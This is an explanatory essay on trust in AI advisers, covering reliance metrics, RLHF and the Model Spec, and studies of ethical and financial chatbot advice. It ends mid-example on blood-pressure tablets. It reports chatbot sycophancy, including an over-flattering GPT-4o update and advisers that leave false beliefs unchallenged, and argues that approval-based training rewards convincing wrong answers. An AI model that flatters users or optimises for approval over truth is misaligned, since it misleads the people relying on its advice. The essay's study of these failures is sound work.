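# Trust in AI advice: how alignment training and personalisation change it, and when it is warranted

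## What it means to trust an adviser, and how trust is measured

Trust in AI advice is people's willingness to depend on an AI system's recommendations when making a decision. Today these advisers are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run on large language models, which are programs that learn to continue a piece of writing from large amounts of text and that developers then train further to answer questions. People ask chatbots about symptoms, savings, job offers and quarrels with their partners. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists health care, education and personal life among the areas where users now trust such models with consequential decisions.

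Most of the vocabulary for describing trust in AI advice is older than chatbots. Organisational researchers worked out in the 1990s what makes one colleague trust another, and engineers who studied pilots and plant operators applied the idea to machines. The measurements come from laboratory studies of advice-taking. Developers now train AI advisers to be helpful and pleasant to deal with, and often give them stored facts about the user. Either step may change how far people believe the advice without changing how often it is right.

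Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) observe in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people who trust a capable assistant too little miss out on its benefits, while those who trust an assistant too much may rely on it where that is unsafe or share information they should have kept private. They also distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, which is a property of whatever the person trusts.

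### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to pay off her mortgage early or put the money into an index fund, and the chatbot recommends the fund. Her trust is her readiness to depend on the chatbot, which a researcher can usually measure only by asking her. Her reliance is whether she then puts the money into the fund. The accuracy of the advice is separate from both, because it depends on the mortgage and the fund.

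In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people who work with automated machinery and defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Studies of AI advice have since adopted this definition. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, had earlier defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor that party. An attitude is slightly different from a willingness, but under both definitions trust comes before the act and matters only to someone who has something to lose.

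People do not always rely on an adviser they trust. According to Lee and See, people's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on an adviser they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts her bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is her best option. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence enters the decision. The two are still related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-rated reliance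 correlated with actually following the AI's recommendations at 0.425, which leaves about four-fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

Some philosophers argue that people can rely on a chatbot but cannot trust it. In their view, relying on something means predicting that it will work, as one does with a bridge, while trusting someone means expecting good motives or kept commitments, and a program has neither. Manzini and colleagues accept that AI systems may lack motives but give two reasons to speak of trust anyway. A user can trust a system derivatively, by trusting the people who built and tested it. Many users also experience the relationship as one of trust even though they know they are dealing with software, and that experience is enough to expose them to harm. The second reason matters more for the empirical questions, because what people feel towards a chatbot can affect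 what they do, whether or not the feeling meets a philosophical definition of trust.

### What people judge when they trust

Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier accounts of why people trust one another and reduced them to three perceived qualities. Ability, which many other authors call competence, is the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular domain. Integrity is adhering to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Benevolence is wanting to do that person good, aside from any personal gain.

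They give the example of a junior employee deciding whether to trust a mentor. The mentor has competence if she knows the profession and the company's politics, and integrity if her words match her actions. The employee may still hesitate to confess a mistake to her, because if she has no particular attachment to him, she might use the information to benefit the company at his expense. Goodwill without competence is not enough either, since a kind mentor who does not know whom to tell about what can seriously damage his career. A perceived lack of competence, integrity or goodwill can undermine trust.

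Lee and See identified counterparts to these qualities in machines. Competence corresponds to performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity corresponds to process, meaning how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence corresponds to purpose, meaning why the designers built it and whether it is being used as they intended. Judging a chatbot's purpose involves judging the company behind it, so Manzini and colleagues hold that users have two objects of trust, the assistant and its developer, whose interests may or may not coincide with the user's. Mayer's definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive, which makes it a demanding test for a commercial product.

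Users can check little of an adviser's competence for themselves, so researchers speak of perceived competence, which is how able the user believes the adviser to be, whatever its real accuracy. Mayer and colleagues argued that competence is specific to a domain, so an engineer's technical skill doesn't imply that she can soothe an important customer. Chatbots make such inferences tempting because they answer questions on tax law and on chest pain with the same fluency. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this versatility can foster an illusion of universal competence.

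People also differ in how readily they trust anyone, a trait that Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. Older evidence suggests that trusting people are not easy to fool. Lee and See report an experiment on monitoring automation in which participants who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency noticed 53.4 per cent of the machine's failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for those who scored low. A possible explanation, which Lee and See thought worth investigating, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

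### Trust that fits the adviser's real ability

More trust is not necessarily better, because people can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See describe pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

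Their standard is that trust should match capability. Trusting a machine more than its real capability warrants is overtrust, which leads to misuse, and trusting it less is distrust, which leads to disuse. Trust should also be specific to the task, so a good match on average is not enough. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally to tidy up a cover letter and to check two medicines for a dangerous interaction may have the right average level of trust and still be badly wrong about the medicines. Trust should also change when the system or the situation changes.

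Researchers apply a parallel standard to reliance on single pieces of advice. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. The standard is strict, and whether anyone can meet it depends on the kind of mistakes the adviser makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which have no pattern a person could detect, from systematic ones, which a person can learn to recognise. If every error is random, the user can do no better than always following an adviser that is right more often than she is, and never following one that is right less often. Judging case by case helps only if she can detect some difference between wrong advice and right advice. Much of the dispute over chatbots is about whether users can do this.

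### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to measure trust is with a questionnaire. Participants rate statements about whether a system is dependable or whether they would use it again, and the average is their trust score. These scores are easy to collect and record what users feel, but they don't measure whether anyone followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

To observe behaviour, most experiments borrow a procedure from the study of human advice, the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees the advice, and answers again. When the answer is a number, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

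weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant guesses that a city has 400,000 inhabitants, the adviser says 600,000, and the participant revises her guess to 450,000. She has moved 50,000 of the 200,000 between her first guess and the advice, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.25. A participant who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it fully scores 1. If the advice equals the first guess, the formula divides by zero and researchers have to exclude the case. The calculation doesn't use the true population, so a participant with a weight of 0.9 may have judged the adviser well or may have been too trusting.

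For choices between options, the equivalent measures are proportions. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the agreement fraction, which is the share of all final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the system's answer. Neither measure takes into account whether the participant or the system was right.

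Schemmer and colleagues designed two measures of reliance on advice. A final answer that matches correct advice proves very little if the participant would have given it anyway, so they also record the participant's answer before the advice is shown. Every question then falls into one of eight combinations: first answer right or wrong, advice right or wrong, final answer right or wrong. They discard the four in which the advice repeats the first answer, because there they can't tell whether the participant relied on the advice or on their own judgement. They calculate two ratios from the remaining four.

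- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of the user's errors that she corrects when the advice is right. The denominator is every case with a wrong first answer and right advice, and the numerator is those cases that end in a right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that she keeps when the advice is wrong. The denominator is every case with a right first answer and wrong advice, and the numerator is again those that end in a right answer.

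*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes the same definitions as sums over questions. Küper, Lodde and colleagues applied them to dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025). A user who perfectly distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice scores 100 per cent on both RAIR and RSR. A user who always follows the advice has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of 0, and a user who never follows it has the reverse.

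Researchers have not agreed on which of these measures to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that assessed appropriate reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR. The choice of measure affects the results. For example, when a user and an adviser independently make the same mistake and the user sticks to it, the older method counts this as overreliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case.

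The procedure also has weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory often do not decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, and that writing down a first answer may anchor the second. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues add that many life choices people might discuss with a chatbot have no benchmark for a correct answer, so neither RAIR nor RSR can be computed.

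### A worked example

An invented example shows how trust, reliance and accuracy combine. A user answers 100 two-option questions and gets 60 right on her own. Her adviser is right 80 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of hers. At first she is cautious, with a RAIR of 50 per cent and an RSR of 75 per cent. Later she trusts the adviser more, and her RAIR rises to 75 per cent while her RSR falls to 25 per cent. The table gives the number of questions in each combination of right and wrong answers from her and the adviser, and how many she finally gets right. The last three columns give the same figures for an adviser that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

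| Her first answer / the advice | Questions, 80% adviser | Right if cautious | Right if trusting | Questions, 60% adviser | Right if cautious | Right if trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right / right | 48 | 48 | 48 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| right / wrong | 12 | 9 | 3 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| wrong / right | 32 | 16 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| wrong / wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 75 | 100 | 66 | 60 |

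When she trusts the better adviser more, she corrects eight more of her errors but gives up six answers she had right, so her score rises from 73 to 75. With the weaker adviser, the same change in behaviour corrects six more errors but loses twelve right answers, so her score drops from 66 to 60, which is what she would have scored with no adviser. A questionnaire would show the same rise in trust in both cases. Extra trust raises this user's score only if the adviser is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

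Although the user's score rose from 73 to 75, she also stopped distinguishing right advice from wrong. When she was cautious, she changed her answer in half of the disagreements where the advice was right and in a quarter of those where it was wrong, so she had some ability to tell the difference. When she was trusting, she changed it in three-quarters of disagreements in both cases. Her score improved only because the adviser was good, and she would have scored 80 by copying all its answers.

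The cautious user and the weaker adviser each score 60 alone and 66 together. This is the only result in the table that shows what Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity, where a human and an AI together make better decisions than the AI would alone.

The same pattern appears in real experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the features behind a prediction, and lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The intervals around both effects were wide, from about one point or less to more than twenty. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026) gave 462 working adults a series of judgments in which the AI always recommended the option that the participant had not chosen. Half of the participants also received remarks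 that acknowledged and affirmed their reasoning. These remarks raised the odds of switching to the AI's option by about 80 per cent when the participant had been wrong and by about 50 per cent when the participant had been right. The difference was not statistically significant. The remarks made the advice more influential whether it was right or wrong, but the design cannot establish whether they made people less sensitive to accuracy, because the advice was right exactly when the participant was wrong.

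### Aversion to algorithms and appreciation of them

Two well-known findings, that people sometimes give machine advice too little weight and sometimes a great deal, seem at first to contradict each other. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the first algorithm aversion in 2015. Participants who had watched a statistical algorithm make forecasts, including errors, became less willing to bet on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the algorithm do better. People appeared to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

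Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it algorithm appreciation. Their participants made numerical estimates, then revised them after receiving advice. They gave the same advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals with forecasting experience gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, which made the professionals' estimates less accurate.

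The findings are compatible because the participants who showed aversion had seen the machine fail, while those who showed appreciation were mostly judging advice without any record of its errors. Chatbot users are often in the second position, since they ask about things they cannot check and seldom learn how the advice turned out. Applying the findings to chatbots is only an extrapolation, however, because the algorithms in both papers gave forecasts and estimates without any conversation. Neither tendency is a fault in itself. As in the table, whether discounting the advice is a mistake depends on how good the advice is.

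### How developers shape an adviser's behaviour

After its first, general stage of training, a language model continues text. Given a medical question, it might produce three more questions, as a page from a health forum would. Developers then use alignment training to make the model behave as people want or as written principles require. One example can illustrate all the methods. A man writes that he feels fine and asks whether he can stop taking his blood-pressure tablets.

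In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to many questions like this one, and the developer trains the model to produce similar answers. The method depends on what the writers know and how many examples they can write.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two or more answers about the tablets, and a human rater picks the one she prefers instead of writing her own. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot step by step so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. This process rewards predicted approval, and a rater who knows little about blood pressure can approve of a wrong answer.

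Training on written principles reduces dependence on individual raters. The developer writes rules, for instance that the model should not encourage people to stop prescribed medicines without seeing a doctor. A model then revises draft answers to follow the rules, or chooses which of two answers follows them better, and the developer uses the results as training material. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document of principles a constitution. Developers commonly combine all three methods.

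The remaining two ways change the text the trained model receives and leave the model itself as it is. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running a service places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A pharmacy chain might instruct its chatbot to refer every question about dosage to a pharmacist. Companies can rewrite these instructions in minutes, and two services built on the same model can give quite different advice because their system prompts differ.

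Personalisation often works by storing facts about the user, from a profile or earlier conversations, and adding the relevant ones to the model's input. If the man has mentioned that he had a stroke two years ago, that fact may change the answer about the tablets, and it should. Tailoring uses facts like this to change the advice or to phrase it in familiar terms. Matching instead gives the adviser the user's own opinions, values or personality. A chatbot that adopts the man's dislike of doctors is matching him, which adds no information about his blood pressure to the answer.

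Opinion is divided on whether AI advisers deserve the trust they receive. Manzini and colleagues argue that trust is justified when users have evidence that the system and its developer are competent and have aims that align with the user's own. Others worry that people mistake a model's fluent, confident and agreeable manner for reliability, a concern Ibrahim and colleagues set out most fully. Critics of RLHF add that training on human approval strengthens that manner faster than it improves the advice. Some expect personalisation to make advice more reliable because the adviser knows the user's circumstances, while others expect that people who feel understood will follow good and bad advice alike.

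## The case that aligned advisers deserve trust

Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a company that builds AI assistants, give the fullest defence of the idea that people can be right to trust an AI adviser. They set out what would have to be true of an assistant and its developer for trust to be justified, and what evidence would entitle a user to believe it. They don't claim that any existing chatbot deserves trust. The assistants they had in mind would plan, book and pay on a user's behalf, and in 2024 they still described these as a future technology.

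### The argument

Trust can be justified in the sense that the adviser is trustworthy, or in the sense that the user has good reasons to think so. Either can be true without the other, because a user can have excellent evidence for an adviser that is about to fail, or pick a good one by luck. Manzini and colleagues hold that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but people can only act on the evidence they have, so the practical test is whether that evidence supports trust. If it does, trusting the adviser is reasonable but not required.

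On this account, an assistant is trustworthy if it is competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. Alignment here covers integrity and benevolence, the two qualities that Mayer and colleagues listed alongside competence. A competent but misaligned assistant is dangerous. Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. Misalignment can also be accidental. If a developer fine-tunes a medical assistant on a Reddit forum where laypeople discuss their illnesses, its advice will probably sound compelling but be unsafe.

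The argument then moves from the assistant to its developer, because an assistant has these qualities only if its developer has the competence to build a capable system, and the competence, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. Developers have a commercial reason to serve users well, since satisfied customers stay, but this can conflict with their aim of making money. Users are badly placed to notice when that happens because, unlike the developer, they don't know what the system optimises for or what tests it has passed.

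For the woman deciding between her mortgage and an index fund, this means asking four questions. Is the chatbot competent to advise on mortgages and funds? Does its advice serve her interests or a fund provider's? Can the company build a chatbot that is competent and serves her interests? Does the company want to?

### What evidence the conditions require

Manzini and colleagues look for evidence that an assistant deserves trust in its design, in the developer's practices and in outside governance. Evidence of competence comes from rigorous evaluation throughout development and monitoring after release. They say most evaluations test the model alone, though harm often arises from how people use it, so they also want experiments, interviews and surveys with users. For alignment, the developer has to show that it has worked to prevent accidental misalignment. It also has to understand which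 features lead people to believe an assistant is aligned when it isn't. In their view, a friendly manner can be harmless, as when a tutor that seems friendly helps a child persist with calculus without giving her false beliefs about what it can do.

A developer can show its competence by consulting domain experts such as doctors or financial planners, documenting which uses are appropriate, and employing testers who work independently of the product team. Its motives are the hardest thing to document. Published principles and internal review bodies are some evidence of good motives, especially if the company makes claims precise enough for others to test. But Manzini and colleagues point out that tobacco companies misled customers about smoking and that Volkswagen cheated on emissions. They also note that a company improves its reputation as soon as it signs a voluntary commitment, and often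 faces few consequences for breaking it. They therefore want regulators, standards bodies and independent auditors to check what developers say about themselves.

Even all of this together would signal trustworthiness but not prove it, because the systems are too complex to predict fully.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The company first released it in May 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. Several of its provisions concern advice.

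On honesty, OpenAI said of the February 2025 edition that its models should help users make their own best decisions and not steer them with an agenda. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 edition clarifies how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises in a question and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On flattery, The Decoder quoted the company's aim that a model should be a "firm sounding board" instead of handing out praise. On dependence, OpenAI added a section in October 2025, "Respect real-world ties", that discourages language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even when the user treats it as a companion. Its examples include relationship advice and loneliness.

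OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Under the heading "No other objectives", OpenAI commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This commitment addresses the holiday example almost directly.

Some of these provisions are more binding than others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, from defaults that users or the companies building on the model can change. The section "Respect real-world ties" is root-level, but most of the February 2025 edition consisted of guidelines that could be changed, so a chatbot inside another company's product may follow different ones.

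A published rule is evidence of what a company intends, and outsiders can hold the company to it. It is weaker evidence of how the model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how far models follow their developers' rules, points to an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which the Model Spec already prohibited. OpenAI has since built tests for compliance. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents them and calls the Spec a "north star" towards which the company keeps adjusting its systems. Such tests are useful, but OpenAI is evaluating its own models.

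The release notes also include a small example of how serving users' preferences can differ from serving their interests. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in two of its settings because users preferred faster responses. Most of them may have been right to prefer speed, but someone asking when to start drawing a pension would probably benefit more from the extra thinking time.

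### Advice on moral dilemmas

This would matter little if AI systems could not give good advice. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested GPT-4 on ethical dilemmas, a field where many philosophers expected machines to fail. They had it answer twenty letters from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. All twenty letters had appeared after the model's release in March 2023, so it could not have learned Appiah's answers in training. The researchers also showed it one of his replies as an example of style, so that raters would not be choosing on style alone.

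They recruited 187 people for a pilot in the autumn of 2023: 100 laypeople, 69 MBA students, and 18 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. None of them knew which answers came from the AI. Some rated the usefulness of single answers on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. Others saw both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one, picking GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. Laypeople chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, the 11 experts assigned to this task 55.5 per cent, and MBA students 51.3 per cent. Only the laypeople's preference differed significantly from an even split.

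The main experiment tested whether 642 laypeople would accept such advice. One group read only the dilemmas and preferred advice from an AI such as ChatGPT over a human expert's for 27.4 per cent of them. A second group read both answers with their sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8 per cent of cases. A third group read the same answers without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7 per cent.

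The jump from 27 to 47 per cent looks like people changing their minds once they see good advice, as Meincke and colleagues had predicted. But they acknowledge that the question also changed. The first group said whom they would like to hear from, while the second said which answer would be more useful to the reader, so part of the jump may come from the wording. The rise from 47 to 54 per cent is easier to interpret, because both groups judged identical texts and answered the same question. Knowing that an answer came from an AI lowered its share by about seven percentage points.

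That penalty is a mild form of algorithm aversion. It did little harm in the experiment, where the alternative was advice from a distinguished philosopher that was about as good. It does more harm when the alternative is no advice at all, as it usually is for people with a dilemma, since a newspaper column can answer very few of them.

The experiment measured how useful the advice seemed, since moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check it against. The researchers concede that participants judged the substance and the writing together, so GPT-4 may have received some votes for its fluent prose. In four of the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether to move unattended beach gear, participants favoured the AI less after reading its answer. Appiah had told those readers plainly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract. GPT-4 is more than three years old, so the results are a poor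 guide to what current models can do.

### Advice on saving and investing

Advice on household finance is easier to check, because economists can compare it with a theory of how people should spread spending and risk over their lives. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied much newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked about 1,000 adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the models' answers from age 22 to 89.

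Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that the models gave better advice than the researchers had expected from the questions people asked, such as where to invest $50 and then $25 a month. The models told people to save while working, hold diversified stock funds and take less risk after 45. Compared with what respondents were already doing, following this advice would have left nearly everyone over 30 with a sizeable cushion of savings. For people who cannot afford a human adviser, that difference is an estimate of how much money they would lose by ignoring the advice. The estimate comes from a simulation, since nobody followed the advice for sixty years.

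The advice had faults too. It told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply even when they had savings, and it let portfolios drift when a good adviser would have rebalanced them. Women and people with little financial knowledge received more cautious investment advice, which compounded to about $50,000 less wealth at 60, and people who had never used AI for financial advice ended up almost $100,000 behind those who had. According to Choukhmane and colleagues, about two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings between men and women came from how they wrote their questions. The rest appeared when the researchers changed only the gender label on an identical question. Some of that could be reasonable, since women live longer on average, but users can't question the difference if they see only their own answer.

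There is also some evidence that people tell an AI things they would hide from a person. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones but were reluctant to tell the human advisers about embarrassing mistakes. People were more willing to discuss a medical emergency with a financial adviser than to discuss frivolous spending. An adviser who knows about the spending can give better advice, so an AI might sometimes be more useful even if it is less competent. This openness can also harm people if the company providing the AI misuses what they tell it.

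### Correcting false beliefs about money

A good adviser sometimes has to tell people that they are wrong. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026, could do this. In three experiments, American workers rated their agreement with ten common financial misconceptions on a scale from −100 to 100, without knowing that they were misconceptions. Typical examples were that past returns predict future ones and that fees hardly matter. Each participant then explained why they found their highest-rated statement compelling, and the chatbot responded to that explanation. The researchers had given it finance professors' reasons for rejecting the belief.

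In the first experiment, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement that participants had also discussed with a chatbot. The change was still present ten days later among participants who returned. People mostly moved to a neutral position rather than rejecting the misconception.

The second experiment compared four groups. In one, the researchers instructed the chatbot to correct the belief, and agreement fell by 49 points relative to a group that did an unrelated task. In another, they instructed the same model to engage with the belief without trying to correct it. Average agreement barely moved in this group, but 27.6 per cent of participants increased their agreement with the misconception by at least five points, compared with 10.8 per cent after the unrelated task and about 20 per cent of people who only wrote down their reasons,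 with no chatbot.

Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot needs an explicit instruction to correct false beliefs. They suggest that an adviser that discusses a false belief without challenging it makes the belief seem respectable. GPT-4o's own views may have contributed. When the researchers asked it five times how far it agreed with each misconception, its average answer was agreement for several of them, and for some its answers varied between agreement and disagreement. Zaino reports that So has also blamed the sycophancy of off-the-shelf chatbots.

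More conversation and more attentive participants could explain some of the 49 points. Only participants in the correcting group had a conversation of several turns, so they had more exposure to the chatbot as well as a different kind. The researchers also excluded people from that group who sent too few relevant messages, and kept 76 per cent of it, compared with 99 per cent of the group whose chatbot did not correct. All three experiments measured stated beliefs, not whether participants then invested differently.

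The most useful finding for defenders of AI advice is that people who found the chatbot more credible changed their minds more. In the third experiment, participants who received arguments pitched well below their level of financial knowledge rated the AI as less competent and shifted about 29 points less than those who received arguments at their level. More complex arguments did no better than matched ones. A user who distrusts an adviser will therefore keep a mistaken belief even when the adviser tells them an unwelcome truth. But in the first experiment, the people with the least financial knowledge found the chatbot most credible, and they would have had the most trouble noticing a bad argument.

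### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Philosophers who hold that people can rely on a program but cannot trust it would object to the argument's alignment condition. In their view, a friend who sends you to a bad hotel for a commission has betrayed you, but a program that does the same has not, because it was never loyal to you.

Manzini and colleagues reply that users can trust an assistant through its makers, and that many users experience the relationship as one of trust. They also argue that depending on an AI system involves uncertainty, which is a mark of trust. AI systems are hard to predict because they learn from data, sometimes act in ways their developers didn't intend, and work in settings nobody fully anticipated. This last reply is weak, because a farmer depends on the weather and is uncertain about it, but doesn't trust it. Manzini and colleagues themselves note that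 uncertainty about a person has a different origin from uncertainty about a machine, since a person's motives may let you down and a machine has none.

The reply about the makers is stronger, and with it most of the argument survives even if the philosophers are right. The argument can be restated, without mentioning motives, to require that the assistant's advice dependably serve the user's interests. The requirements for the developer can stay as they are, because companies are made up of people who have motives and can break commitments. When OpenAI writes that it will not optimise answers for revenue, it makes a promise in the ordinary sense, and users could fairly feel betrayed if the company broke it. The objection therefore changes whom users should hold responsible, but does not change the need for evidence.

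### Whether users can check

In practice, a user can seldom verify any of the conditions. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice*, by a finance professor, describes Suzy, who is 63 and asks a chatbot when to claim her Social Security pension. She gets a calm, organised answer with its reasoning laid out, and follows it. The answer may have ignored that her spouse is younger and in poor health, which can reverse the calculation. Suzy is unlikely to notice the omission, because if she knew enough to do so, she would have had little need for the advice.

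Alignment is no easier for users to see. The chatbot that corrected financial misconceptions and the one that left more people convinced of them ran on the same model with different instructions, and users of a commercial service don't usually see those instructions. Users also cannot tell whether a product recommendation was paid for by reading it. Vereckey reports that Vanguard's products appeared in 6 per cent of the models' answers about money and iShares' in 3.4 per cent, although fewer than 0.4 per cent of the questions mentioned either company. Both sell ordinary index funds, and there may be nothing wrong with suggesting them.

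Manzini and colleagues largely accept this, and they propose relying less on the user's trust. A patient who knows nothing about a surgeon's motives can still have what some philosophers call confidence, which rests on licences, professional norms and laws that govern the surgeon regardless of those motives. The more evidence of this sort there is, the less anyone needs to trust. On this view, people should depend on an AI adviser only as far as is supported by assurance from outside parties who don't profit from the adviser's popularity.

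This reply is sound, but it rests the case for trusting AI advisers on institutions that are still immature. Manzini and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI lacked the settled standards of older professions, and left open how much evaluation would be enough. AI advisers also change faster than surgeons do, so an audit of one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI, for example, announced three updates to the style or quality of its Instant models in the five weeks to 16 March 2026. Responsibility can also be split, with one company training the model and another writing the instructions and selling the service. An audit of the model alone would have missed the difference between the two financial chatbots.

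Auditors also need something to measure against. Choukhmane told Vereckey that AI financial advice still lacks clear benchmarks, particularly for how it should vary between people. Narrower checks are already possible. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same questions about known misconceptions five times and found its answers inconsistent. An auditor could repeat that test on every new version of a bank's chatbot, with the bank's own instructions in place. Auditors can't run such a test with the letters to The Ethicist, because nobody has the right answers to compare with.

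## The case that training on human approval makes wrong answers convincing

Like auditors of ethical advice, the raters who help train a chatbot often have no right answer to check against, so they choose the answer that looks better. If a wrong answer sometimes looks better than a right one, RLHF will reward it, and users will receive the kind of wrong answer that has already convinced raters. On this view, trust in a chatbot can rise because training has made its mistakes harder to notice.

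In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit to argue that RLHF makes a model indifferent to truth, because it rewards the impression of reliability and truth has no influence on the reward. For example, if asked when a parcel will arrive, a chatbot with no access to shipping records may reply that it should take three to five business days. DeVilling does not call this a lie, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The claim that truth has no influence on the reward is too strong, since raters can prefer true answers when they recognise them. But they don't always recognise them, and the mathematics of RLHF shows how much training can enlarge a small error in their judgment.

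### How raters' choices become a reward

A reward model has to turn choices between pairs of answers into a score for each single answer. Developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same question, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent. Turned round, the formula gives the reward gap that corresponds to any split among the raters:

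r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The developer adjusts the reward model until its probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Those probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change them. Neither formula contains a term for whether an answer is true, so truth can affect the reward only by affecting what raters choose.

The developer then changes the chatbot's policy, which is the probability that it gives each possible answer to a question. The aim is a high average reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy:

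objective = average reward − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its starting probability, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed and positive otherwise. β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets training change the policy a lot to increase reward.

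This problem has an exact solution. Write π₀(y) for the starting probability of an answer y, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and rearranging gives

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(new policy, π*)

The first term does not depend on the new policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the new policy equals π*. The best policy is therefore the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward / β), then rescaled.

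### An invented example

Suppose a man who feels fine asks a model whether he can stop his blood-pressure tablets, and the model has two possible answers. The wrong answer is a confident yes. The right answer is that stopping is probably unsafe, that the model can't be certain without knowing his history, and that he should see his doctor. Suppose also that raters prefer the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

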